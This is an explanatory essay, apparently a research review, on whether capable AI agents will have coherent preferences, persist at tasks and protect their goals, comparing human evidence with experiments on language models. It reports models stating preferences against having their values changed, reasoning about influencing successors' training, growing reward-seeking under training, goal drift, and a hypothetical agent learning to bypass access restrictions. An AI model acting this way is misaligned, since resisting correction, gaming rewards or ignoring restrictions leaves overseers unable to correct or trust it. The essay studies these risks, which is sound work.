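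Another critic imagined giving the United States Congress the power to achieve almost anything it wanted. The scientists ranked Congress as one of the least coherent organizations on the list, but it would presumably still try to keep its power and budget. This supports Omohundro's prediction without assuming that the system is a perfect maximizer. However, incoherence could also slow Congress down, because its members might spend years failing to agree on what to do with their power.

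Incoherence might also be easier to notice. Sohl-Dickstein argues that a coherent system with a slightly wrong goal could seem cooperative until the difference mattered, whereas an incoherent one would misbehave at every stage of its development. If he is right, this is an advantage, because developers can fix faults they notice. But it doesn't help with a system that is erratic in most situations and reliably harmful in one that nobody has tested.

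Another reply is that clever behaviour can look incoherent to people who don't understand it. Sohl-Dickstein raises this possibility himself, writing that crows may be as coherent as sea anemones, but that we understand fewer of their actions because crows are smarter. Similarly, a ball rolling downhill is easy to describe as minimizing its potential energy, while nobody can write a formula for what a parent wants, even though the parent is far better at getting around obstacles such as a locked gate. If the scientists rated entities as coherent when they were easy to describe, the survey mostly shows that intelligent things are complicated.

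### The case against fixed goals

*Contra "Strong Coherence"* makes a more precise case against supercoherent AI. A strongly coherent system has "immutable terminal goals", which it pursues for their own sake and never changes. More formally, all its decisions approximately maximize the expected value of "a single fixed utility function over states". The definition therefore requires both expected-utility maximization and stable goals. An agent could obey von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms today and still not meet this definition if its goals changed next year.

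According to the post, neither people nor other animals fit the definition. Evolution selected mammals for passing on their genes, but they came to value play, friendship and love for their own sake. The post favours shard theory, which holds that values are "contextual influences on decision making" that grow stronger or weaker with experience. Someone's love of dogs affects what she does at an animal shelter but not how she files her taxes. The post argues that those who expect strong coherence should explain why people, animals and AI models don't already have it.

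Soares uses the same evolutionary history to argue that a trained system will pursue something other than its training target, while *Contra "Strong Coherence"* uses it to argue that the system won't have one fixed goal. Both conclusions can be true. A system with a shifting collection of aims, none of them quite what its developers intended, would fit the history best.

The post describes itself as "low confidence speculation", and the first commenters accepted some of its premises. One agreed that values may be contextual influences but thought agents would gradually stop these influences from interfering with each other. An agent could do this for the things it cares about most without ever acquiring one utility function for everything. The dog lover might stop buying toys that her dog destroys in a minute so she can afford the vet, and never develop an exact exchange rate between dogs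 and diamonds.

Others replied that an inconsistent agent can build a consistent one, so humans could build strongly coherent AI even if they never become strongly coherent themselves, just as they built aircraft without growing wings. The post's author answered that nobody knows how to design a sophisticated intelligence directly, and that the search and training methods people use don't produce utility maximizers. That is a reason to doubt that strongly coherent AI will appear by default, but it doesn't show that nobody could build it on purpose. One commenter responded with a simple design, in which a program repeatedly gets plans from a capable mind, scores each one against a fixed goal and carries out the best. The commenter admitted this would be somewhat inefficient, but expected it to improve with enough determination.

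The author also asked one of the critics whether he would take a pill that made him maximize a simple utility function. Most people would probably refuse, which suggests that agents with changeable values don't want to make them fixed. But someone who refuses because the pill would make her stop caring about her friends is protecting what she values now. So even an agent without a fixed utility function may resist having its goals changed, much as Omohundro predicted.

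### What human inconsistency refutes

Human inconsistency refutes the idea that every capable agent must have coherent preferences. Berkeley students are capable, yet they didn't reach a perfect CCEI. Human inconsistency counts less against the prediction that nobody will be able to exploit advanced AI, because that prediction concerns how developers and competition will change a product over many versions. People also protect themselves in ways that don't require consistent preferences. Ruth might pay a recruiter twice because she keeps changing her mind about the head of sales, but she would probably get suspicious by the third invoice.

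People are mostly evidence for the prediction that agents will accumulate resources. They have conflicting goals and break their diets, yet they save money, buy land and insure their houses, so an agent doesn't have to be a perfect maximizer to accumulate resources. The evidence on goal protection is less clear. Most people know that their priorities will change as they get older, and few try to prevent it, even though they might refuse a pill that changed their priorities overnight. Human inconsistency therefore weakens the claim that any intelligent agent will guard its goals against every change, but not the claim that it will resist a sudden one.

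Circular preferences are not evidence against the prediction about obstacles. Marta has them, and she still drove through the snow to her auctions. Evidence against it would be people who regularly complete difficult projects even though they give up or change their aim at each setback. People do provide evidence against a broader prediction, that a system that learns to overcome obstacles in one task becomes unstoppable in every task. Ruth overcame a lawsuit and two near-bankruptcies, but she still can't resist dessert. An AI system might likewise be relentless about fixing software but stop as soon as someone asks.

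Human inconsistency is least informative about whether copies of an AI system would share a wrong aim, because inconsistent agents can still make the same mistake. People who disagree about politics, food and music mostly give the same wrong answer when they first hear the bat-and-ball question. If people with different genes and childhoods can share an error, copies of a single model could too, however erratic each is in other ways. Human inconsistency does show that an intelligent agent can pursue different aims in different situations, so a fault that appears in one setting may not appear in the next.

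## What have tests of AI systems found about each property?

More capable AI models tend to have fewer circular preferences, and they can complete longer tasks. But their choices still depend on irrelevant details such as the order of the options. Some agents that stay on task by themselves drift from it when they take over from a weaker agent. Few researchers have measured two of the properties in the same models. In the most direct comparison, models with consistent rankings didn't do better work for the outcomes they ranked highest.

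Nearly all these tests concern language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. When researchers say a model "prefers" something, they mean that the model tends to choose it, whether or not the model feels anything.

### Do models have circular preferences?

For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes from a list of 500 by answering "A" or "B". The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and used the share of answers choosing an outcome as the probability that the model prefers it to the other.

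They then looked for cycles in random sets of three outcomes. A model that chose at random between each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of the sets, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular. The largest models produced cycles in less than 1% of sets.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether one utility function could account for a model's choices. They gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)), where Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. If the parrot has an average utility of 1, a kayak has 0, and both have a spread of 0.7, the distance is about 1 and the model should choose the parrot 84% of the time. These predictions were more accurate for larger models, which also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes,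 as expected-utility maximization requires.

A consistent ranking can still be objectionable. For example, the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

The method hides some inconsistency by combining both orders. A model that always answers "A" chooses each outcome half of the time, so it looks indifferent even though its answers depend entirely on the order. The method also measures only stated preferences, which had no consequences for the models. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, even the largest models named their highest-utility option only a little over 60% of the time. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) likewise reports that preferences inferred from choices with uncertain results describe models' later actions much better than stated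 preferences do.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore made 20 models carry out their choices. In one experiment, each model saw 900 pairs of questions, mostly real ones from Quora, and had to answer the question it picked from each pair. More capable models tended to have fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and cycle frequency.

Some of these cycles arose because models tended to pick whichever option was in a certain position. Without the models that did this most, the correlation was −0.60. In a similar experiment with professional tasks, the correlation without them was −0.25, which was not reliably different from zero. Wang and colleagues still count cycles caused by position as incoherence, and a trader who controlled the order of the options could exploit them.

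### Consistent rankings, inconsistent amounts

A model can rank options consistently and still contradict itself about how much better one is than another. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models how much a person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotels. Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay 300 dollars for a direct flight and 220 for one with a stop, but would pay 150 to switch from the second to the first. All three answers favour the direct flight, but the first two imply that it is worth 80 dollars more to her, and the third implies 150.

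Ford and colleagues found large contradictions of this kind, which no single utility function could reproduce. The models were judging someone else's preferences, so the result is better evidence about whether to trust an AI shopping assistant than about the models' own preferences.

Models have done much better on budget choices. Andrews describes a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, divided budgets in choices about risk, time, sharing and food. Its average critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people's scores in comparable experiments. But each choice involved only two goods, and the experiment used relatively few budgets. Andrews also cites research in which telling a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert made its choices much less consistent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026)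 warns that such results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject.

### Which rules of choice do models break?

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had 12 models choose between investments, each described by its expected return and risk. They scored each model on several rules, with 1 as a perfect score.

| What a consistent chooser does | Range of scores |
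|---|---|
| Avoids an investment with a lower return and more risk | 1.00 for every model |
| Has no cycles | 0.86 to 1.00 |
| Treats two identical investments equally, whichever label they have | 0.00 to 0.84 |
| Keeps the same odds between two investments when a clearly worse third one is added | 0.12 to 0.92 |

The low scores for identical investments matter little, because either choice gives the same result. Adding a worse third option can matter if it changes which of two closely matched investments the model picks. Such a change would violate a rule economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. This rule differs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which concerns gambles.

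*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms directly. Models complied more often when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. With reasoning switched on, the small model Qwen3-4B accepted almost exactly those gambles worth more on average than the sure payment. By contrast, all 12 models in Buchanan and Foster's experiment avoided risk to some degree. The format may explain the difference, since Buchanan and Foster required an immediate one-letter answer, and a model with room to reason may treat the question as an arithmetic problem.

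Tak and colleagues also changed a model's choices by describing an emotion in the prompt. When told to feel even mild fear, the model never gambled, but its compliance with the axioms fell only modestly. A model can therefore be fairly coherent under each of two prompts and still have different preferences under them.

Developers can also change these preferences more permanently. Buchanan and Foster further trained one model to adopt a chosen attitude to risk, and its later choices closely matched the target. So a coherent preference in a language model is not necessarily hard to change.

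### How long can agents stay on task?

METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures how long a task can be before a model fails at it half of the time, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. This "time horizon" doubled about every seven months on average between 2019 and 2025, according to the summary in Menon, Saebo and colleagues' *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026). It was about an hour in the spring of 2025, and at that rate it would reach eight hours by the end of 2026. The strongest models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

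A longer time horizon doesn't necessarily mean greater persistence. Suppose an agent never gives up, but has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step. It has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps (0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5). If its chance of a mistake falls to 0.5%, it has an even chance of completing a task of about 138 steps. Its time horizon has doubled because it makes fewer mistakes, although it is no more persistent.

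Vending-Bench, a 2025 test in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, has a similar problem. Its designers say it measures "long-term coherence". But an agent could lose money by forgetting an order, setting bad prices or no longer trying, and none of these faults would show that its preferences are circular.

### Do agents drift from their goals?

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal during a long task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested for it by having agents manage a simulated investment fund. An agent might be told to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. It would then receive emails from unhappy stakeholders and news of more profitable rivals, though no message contained a direct instruction to change its goal.

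The drift score compares the agent's investments under pressure with those it made without pressure. If the agent put 80% of its budget into low-emission companies without pressure and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2.

All four models tested, which dated from 2024, drifted to some degree. When simply told to maximize profit, they scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Drift nearly disappeared when the researchers added that profit was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore emissions completely.

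The agents had more trouble changing course. In another version of the test, they first had to make money so that they could reduce emissions later. The longer this phase lasted, the more they drifted from the emissions goal afterwards. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of making money, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted only minimally after 64. Agents were more likely to keep shares that conflicted with their goal than to buy more of them.

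Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the first phase with a meaningless message of the same length, most agents drifted much less, so the length of the text was not the main cause. When the researchers replaced the agents' earlier replies with gibberish, drift grew with the number of such replies. This suggests that the agents were partly copying patterns in their own earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

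Copying its own past actions can also make an agent look more persistent than it is. An agent that has bought low-emission shares thirty times may buy them again because it is copying its earlier purchases rather than still pursuing its goal.

Menon and colleagues ran the same simulation with newer models from 2025. All of them kept to their goal for 30 rounds under pressure, apart from minor fluctuations. But when they took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the assigned goal. The same failure could occur when a company has a cheap model start a job and a better one finish it. Taking over had a different effect in a simulated emergency room, so the results from the investment fund may not apply everywhere.

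Too much persistence can also be a fault. Menon and colleagues changed some agents' instructions halfway through, from maximizing profit to minimizing emissions. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while a version of Sonnet 4.5 that reasoned before acting usually switched to minimizing emissions.

"Goal drift" can mean that an agent's goal changes or that the agent fails to pursue an unchanged goal. At the end of some runs, Arike and colleagues asked each agent what its goal was. GPT-4o mini usually named one that conflicted with its instructions, which looks like a change of goal. Some of Menon and colleagues' agents recognized the right goal and bought the right new shares, but never sold the old ones. This resembles the behavior of people who still want to finish a degree but have stopped going to lectures.

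The goals in these experiments came from written instructions. The experiments don't show whether an agent would also drift from a goal it had acquired during training, which is the more important question for people worried about hidden goals.

### Do models' errors become more random on longer tasks?

Error incoherence, the measure that Hägele and colleagues use, is the share of a model's error that comes from variation between attempts:

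error incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose a model writes a program ten times, and three tests check each version. A pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, so the bias is the distance between the average result and 1.

| | Attempts that pass | Bias² | Variance | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test B | 5 of 10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Test C | 0 of 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
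| All tests | | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.5 |

The model's error incoherence is 0.25 / 1.5, or about 17%. If a better model also passed test C every time, its total error would be only 0.5, but its error incoherence would be 0.25 / 0.5, or 50%. The score would rise because the consistent error had disappeared, even though the results would be no more random.

Hägele and colleagues tested several models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, on science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance.

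Models may reason for longer simply because a question is harder, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had much higher error incoherence than the shorter ones, with similar accuracy. This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes erratic errors, because a model may also reason for longer after its reasoning has gone wrong. When the researchers set a larger reasoning budget, error incoherence usually fell slightly.

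The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error incoherence on easy questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though that trend was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they improved faster at aiming for the right point than at reaching it reliably.

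Averaging several answers to the same question reduced the variance, as statistical theory predicts. This is hard to do when an agent acts in the world, since it can't average repeated actions such as sending an email.

### The dispute over "incoherence"

Critics complained that a model that rarely errs can get a very high incoherence score, and the formula shows why. If a model fails a single test with probability *p*, its squared bias is *p*² and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so its error incoherence is 1 − *p*. A model that always fails therefore scores 0%, while one that fails once in a hundred attempts scores 99%, even though it could still pursue a goal very effectively.

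Hägele and colleagues changed their wording after conceding that the word "coherence" had caused confusion. In an earlier abstract, they described models as becoming more "incoherent" the longer they reason, and called the measure "incoherence". They call it "error-incoherence" in the revised paper, though some of the old wording remains.

Hägele and colleagues defended the measure. Developers already work hard to make errors rarer, so the researchers wanted to know what the remaining errors look like. A model that consistently pursued the wrong outcome would show a large bias. Critics answered that a deceptive model might behave well during tests and show its bias only later. The measure also requires a known right answer, and the researchers accept that this limits what it can reveal about open-ended or hidden goals.

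Hägele and colleagues have probably found a real pattern in how these models fail on long tasks, because the formula's quirks don't explain their result. If every test became harder in the same proportion, *p* would rise and error incoherence would fall, but they found that error incoherence rose on longer tasks. This result is much weaker evidence about whether a future system will have a dangerous goal. The researchers worry that bias could come to dominate the errors of more capable models if developers reward the wrong thing in training.

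### Do models protect their goals?

Mazeika and colleagues also tested how models value changes to their own preferences. They took pairs of outcomes that a model had ranked and described a future in which its preference was reversed. Larger models gave lower ranks to futures that reversed their strong preferences. For instance, a model that strongly preferred curing a disease to receiving a kayak would give a low rank to a future in which it preferred the kayak.

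These are only stated preferences, which the researchers say don't show that current models resist being changed. A model's stated preference against the reversal might also reflect the likely effects, since a future AI system that preferred kayaks to cures could be bad for patients.

*Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* reports that models sometimes consider how their current behaviour will affect later versions of the model, and that some describe these successors as future versions of themselves. Training strengthens the behaviour it rewards, so a model that acts with this in mind could influence what its successors do.

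A model might do this to protect goals it believes its developers want, but the same reasoning could lead it to protect bad goals. Evidence that models sometimes behave this way doesn't show that they reliably change the outcome of training.

### Has anyone measured two properties in the same models?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries or adopting different policies. A utility function fitted to some of each model's choices predicted about 94% of the others, so the models' preferences were highly coherent.

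The models then wrote essays, translations, incident reports and summaries of grant proposals for a competition. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the entry won. Other models compared pairs of entries without seeing the prompts.

| Difference between the two prompts | Which entry | How often it won |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | High-ranked | 51% |
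| With or without an appeal to do well | With the appeal | 77% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61% |
| Harmful cause or no cause | Harmful cause | 41% |

A chance to bring about a preferred outcome made no reliable difference to the quality of the models' work. An appeal to do well did improve it, which shows that the models could produce better work and the judges could recognize it. The models may not have treated the sponsor's offer as real, but they produced weaker entries for harmful causes, which suggests that they didn't ignore the offer altogether.

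This is the most direct evidence that AI models can have coherent preferences without a corresponding effort to satisfy them. However, writing one good essay takes effort rather than persistence through setbacks. An experiment on persistence would need to give agents long tasks with obstacles and vary whether success led to an outcome they preferred.

Wang and colleagues also measured something close to diligence in their 20 models. They had each model choose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, then do the version it chose. Some tasks were dull, such as putting words in alphabetical order, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. More capable models were more likely to choose the shorter version when the task was dull. They were also more coherent, in that they had fewer circular preferences.

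When Wang and colleagues gave the models free time and a set of tools, the more capable ones did more. Choosing a shorter task is different from abandoning one, so the results don't show that coherent models are lazy. They also don't show whether, among equally capable models, the more coherent ones are more averse to dull work.

*Utility Engineering* has results on both transitivity and dynamic consistency, although it doesn't present them as a comparison. Larger models had fewer cycles in their preferences, but their choices between money now and money later also fitted a hyperbolic curve better. Ainslie uses this kind of curve to explain broken plans. On one such curve, an amount *A* after *D* months is valued at *A* / (1 + 0.1*D*).

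| | Value of 1,000 dollars | Value of 1,500 dollars six months later |
|---|---|---|
| A year before the first payment | 455 | 536 |
| On the day of the first payment | 1,000 | 938 |

A year ahead, the model would plan to wait for the 1,500 dollars, but on the day the 1,000 dollars was available, it would take that instead. Its preferences could still be transitive on both dates. The researchers didn't test for this reversal, because they inferred the curve from choices in which one payment was always immediate.

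Two studies tested GPT-4o mini. In Buchanan and Foster's experiment, it had a perfect score for transitivity when it chose between investments. In the simulation by Arike and colleagues, which also involved investments, it was the agent most likely to lose sight of its goal after pursuing another one for a while. The tests differed in many ways, and this is only one model. Still, a fund that had checked GPT-4o mini only for circular preferences would have had no warning that it might drift. Researchers could find out how often models have transitive preferences but drift from their goals by giving both tests to many models.

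## When does a finding about people tell us something about an AI system?

Grittier cadets are more likely to finish their training at West Point. This supports a similar prediction about AI agents only if three conditions hold:

- The measure means the same thing. A high grit score has to indicate the same property in an agent as in a cadet.
- The cause is the same. Whatever keeps gritty cadets going has to operate in the agent too.
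- The comparison is the same. The West Point studies compared cadets with one another, which is different from changing a single agent through training.

### Does the measure mean the same thing?

Suppose a bathroom scale is accurate on a wooden floor but reads 3 kilos too high on carpet. It can still show how much weight someone weighed on carpet has gained, but not whether she is heavier than someone weighed on wood. If the error on carpet also varied with humidity, the scale might not even show the gain.

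Psychologists use the term measurement invariance for a test that works the same way in two groups. *Position* (2025), which argues that AI systems need their own tests, explains the idea with a simple model, in which an answer to a questionnaire item depends on the trait:

answer = intercept + loading × trait + noise

The loading is how strongly the trait affects the answer. Strong invariance requires all these parameters to be the same in people and AI models. Metric invariance requires only equal loadings, so it allows a constant error like the one on carpet.

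According to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), Serapio-García and colleagues (2025) found that advanced models trained to follow instructions gave acceptably reliable and valid answers to personality questionnaires. They also found that prompts could change a model's personality scores, and that the new scores predicted its performance in a later task.

*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) tested whether such scores reflect a trait or a habit of choosing high or low numbers. It used pairs of opposite statements, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". On a scale from 1 to 5, an anxious person should agree with the first and disagree with the second. Adding half the difference between the two answers to the midpoint of 3 gives an estimate of the trait. Subtracting 3 from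 the average of the answers gives an estimate of the response bias.

| | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An anxious person | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| A model that favours high numbers | 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| A model that favours low numbers | 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models a 300-item questionnaire and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. For conscientiousness, people's average answers to the two kinds of statement correlated at −0.74, as they should if people respond to the content. The models' answers correlated at +0.64. The researchers estimated the share of the differences due to bias as (1 + correlation) / 2, which gives 13% for people and 82% for models. Across all five personality traits, this share ranged from 9 to 16% for people and from 81 to 90% for models. Five models gave the same answer to every item.

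Response bias would distort results on the Short Grit Scale, because agreeing with the items on consistency of interests lowers that score. A model that answered 4 to everything would score 4 for perseverance and 2 for consistency of interests, so it would look hard-working but fickle. One that always answered 2 would look lazy but steady in its interests, and neither profile would be evidence of how the model works.

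The strongest models did better. The ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, typically had about as much bias as the median person on conscientiousness and roughly twice as much on openness and extraversion. But low bias doesn't show that a model will act as it describes itself.

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 models' answers about their personality and self-regulation with their behaviour. The tests included a card game that measures risk-taking and moral dilemmas in which a user disagreed with the model. Only about 24% of the links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the same direction as in people, where chance would give 50%. Prompting models to be agreeable greatly raised their agreeableness scores but didn't make them noticeably more likely to give in to the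 user. The largest models tended to match the human direction more often, but only Qwen3-235B, at 82%, clearly beat chance.

People's questionnaire answers also correspond poorly to their behavior in laboratory tasks, but they predict some outcomes outside the laboratory, such as who completes training. None of Han and colleagues' tasks measured persistence, so a model's answers about persistence could still be more informative than its answers about agreeableness.

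Models may also recognize what a questionnaire measures and give socially desirable answers, as *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) argues. Pairing opposite statements doesn't solve this, because a model that has learned to sound admirable will agree that it is diligent and disagree that it is lazy, just as a diligent person would. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites research in which the tendency to give socially desirable answers grew as models saw more items, and shifted scores by up to 1.2 standard deviations.

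Models' answers have some structure. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) reports that a single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the differences between 50 models across 45 questionnaires. However, people do not necessarily differ along that dimension.

*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) argues that measurement invariance is too strict a test for models because it is hard to achieve even between human cultures. That is a fair reason not to reject a questionnaire over a small statistical misfit, but Meyer and colleagues found a correlation with the opposite sign, which is a much bigger failure.

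Tests of behaviour don't rely on a model's description of itself, but they can also mislead. If the risky lottery is always option B, a model that tends to answer "B" will seem to like risk. When tasks balanced the labels, Meyer and colleagues found almost no consistency in the models' choices from one item to the next. Minutes of effort are also a poor measure of persistence in AI, because faster chips would change the score. A better measure would be what an agent does after a setback, such as whether it tries again and whether it changes its method. Circular preferences are easier to compare because the definition of a cycle is the same for people and models, though the cause may differ.

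### Do people and AI agents stop for the same reasons?

Psychologists disagree about why people give up on mental work. One theory is that effort uses up a limited resource. Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed another in *An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance* (2013), which explains effort by what people gain and give up by continuing, as they keep comparing their task with the other things they could be doing. *Inattention over time-on-task* explains that the value of persisting usually falls over time while the value of the alternatives rises, and that boredom signals this change.

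For example, a student might value her next hour as follows:

| | Revising | Seeing friends |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | 10 | 5 |
| Second hour | 8 | 6 |
| Third hour | 6 | 7 |

She stops after two hours, though she could continue. In this theory, her tiredness is also a signal to do something else, and differs from the tiredness caused by lack of sleep. Even someone alone in an empty room can daydream instead. *Feeling the force* notes that hard tasks leave less room for daydreaming, which would explain why they feel more tiring. The dispute between the two theories is still open, according to *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control*.

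AI agents have few of these reasons to stop. A model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its output, normally stay fixed while an agent works, so the model doesn't tire between the first step and the thousandth. An agent with a single assignment usually has nothing else to do, though the company that runs it bears an opportunity cost if it wants to use the same chips for another customer.

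There is some evidence of something like boredom in AI models. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models tended to choose the shorter version of a dull task. But the models chose before they started, so this doesn't show that their reluctance grew as they worked.

Agents stop or fail for other reasons:

- Limited context: a model can read only a certain amount of text at once. On a long task, the software around it may have to delete or summarize earlier steps, and the agent can lose track of what it was doing.
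- Accumulated errors: the agent's earlier output becomes part of what it reads next, so one mistake can lead to others. It may also contribute to goal drift.
- Trained stopping habits: a language model ends its turn by producing a special marker, and training affects when it does so. If training rewarded short answers, the agent may declare a job finished too early.
- Outside limits: a user or company may set a maximum time, cost or number of steps.

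Most of the leading models in *AutoLab* stopped too early or ran out of budget, possibly because of trained habits and poor planning rather than boredom. An agent that has lost track of its task needs better notes rather than the break that might help a tired student.

Findings about human fatigue are a poor guide to AI agents, because an agent could keep trying to get past an obstacle for as long as someone kept it running. Even the most driven founders eventually sleep, get bored or go home to their families, but that is no reassurance about agents.

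Findings about confidence may carry over better to AI agents. An agent that estimates its chances could stop because it no longer expects to succeed, as Paul and Morton suspect people often do. Ruth's calculation about whether to finish her product would also apply to an agent with the same costs and aims, because it depends on the project, not on how a human brain works.

### Comparing people is different from training a system

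Everyone in an office breathes air with almost the same amount of oxygen, so oxygen doesn't explain why some of them work better than others, even though they would all die without it. Similarly, the correlation of about 0.18 between grit and performance was measured across the range of grit found among people, so it doesn't show how much persistence matters for machines, which could range from giving up at the first error to trying for months.

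We also can't extend the human trend to such machines. If people who are one standard deviation grittier perform 0.18 standard deviations better, it doesn't follow that a machine ten standard deviations grittier would perform 1.8 standard deviations better. At some point, extra persistence may only mean repeating a failed method, as Fabre's wasp did.

A link found by comparing people can even reverse when one person changes. People who type fast may make fewer mistakes because they have had more practice, but any one of them would make more mistakes by speeding up. Likewise, even if persistent people made more coherent choices, training one model to persist could make its choices less coherent.

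Reinforcement learning has a model attempt tasks many times and makes the kinds of output that earn more reward more likely. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues study why some traits become more common during this process. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures behind such changes, so researchers can test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. Seeking reward is one such strategy, since it could help with almost any task.

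*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. Sufficiently varied training can make reasoning about reward dominant even when it is very rare at the start.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe the process with the Price equation, which biologists use to study natural selection. For a trait that is visible in a model's output, the equation is:

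change in the trait's average = covariance of the trait with the weighting factor

The weighting factor is an output's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Covariance, like correlation, measures whether two things go together. Suppose an agent tries again after a failure in 20% of its attempts at a task, and these attempts earn more reward. One training step multiplies their probability by 1.4 and that of the other attempts by 0.9. The covariance is 0.2 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.08, so the share of persistent attempts rises by 8 percentage points. If later steps favour them in the same ratio, the share grows quickly:

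| Training steps | Share of persistent attempts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 28% |
| 5 | 69% |
| 10 | 95% |

In training, even a weak link between a trait and reward can have a large effect over many steps, because each step changes the model based on that link and the next step starts from the changed model. A correlation among people doesn't build up this way. Persistent students can get slightly better grades every year without the next class being any more persistent.

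Selection also depends on how common a trait is to begin with. If none of a model's outputs show the trait, the covariance is zero and selection can't make it more common. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that researchers could better predict how common a behaviour would become by combining how often it appeared before reinforcement learning with how much it helped to earn reward, neither of which a study of people measures.

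Training can also spread traits that nobody meant to reward. Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that included a suggested answer, and rewarded it only for correct answers. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. For a model that is bad at arithmetic, copying a suggestion that is right half the time is more accurate than guessing among four answers.

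Something similar could happen with persistence. Suppose an agent's persistent attempts often involve getting around access restrictions, and these attempts earn more reward. Training could then make the agent both more persistent and more willing to ignore restrictions. This could happen even though gritty people tend to be conscientious, because the result depends on which traits go together in the agent's own attempts.

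The same reasoning applies to coherence, since training discourages circular preferences only where they lower the reward. If an agent only fixed software and never had to make a circular trade, training might do almost nothing to discourage such preferences.

Researchers can study what training does by comparing versions of one model from different stages of the same training run. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) did this with OpenAI's o3. Each version was taught that its grader would reward one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader would reward. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) found no such effect in Olmo 3, a model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. So even a finding about one AI system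 may not apply to another.

Comparisons between finished models have some of the same weaknesses as comparisons between people. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models tended to have fewer circular preferences, but the 20 models differed in many other ways, so the correlation doesn't show that making one model more capable would remove its circular preferences.

### The case for using human evidence anyway

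People are the best-studied general agents. They work towards goals for decades, in settings that nobody designed as tests, and researchers have followed some of them from birth to middle age. Most AI models become obsolete within a year or two, so nearly all the evidence on how an intelligent agent behaves after 20 years of setbacks is about people.

Some uses of this evidence, such as refuting the claim that every capable agent has coherent preferences, don't require all three conditions. The conditions matter when someone uses the evidence to predict how a particular AI system will behave.

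Experiments on people also avoid some of the problems with correlations. In the Malawi trial, paying school fees made the choices of one group of girls more consistent. Because the classes that received the money were chosen at random, this is evidence about the effect of changing people's circumstances. It suggests that learning can increase coherence, though schooling and reinforcement learning may work in very different ways.

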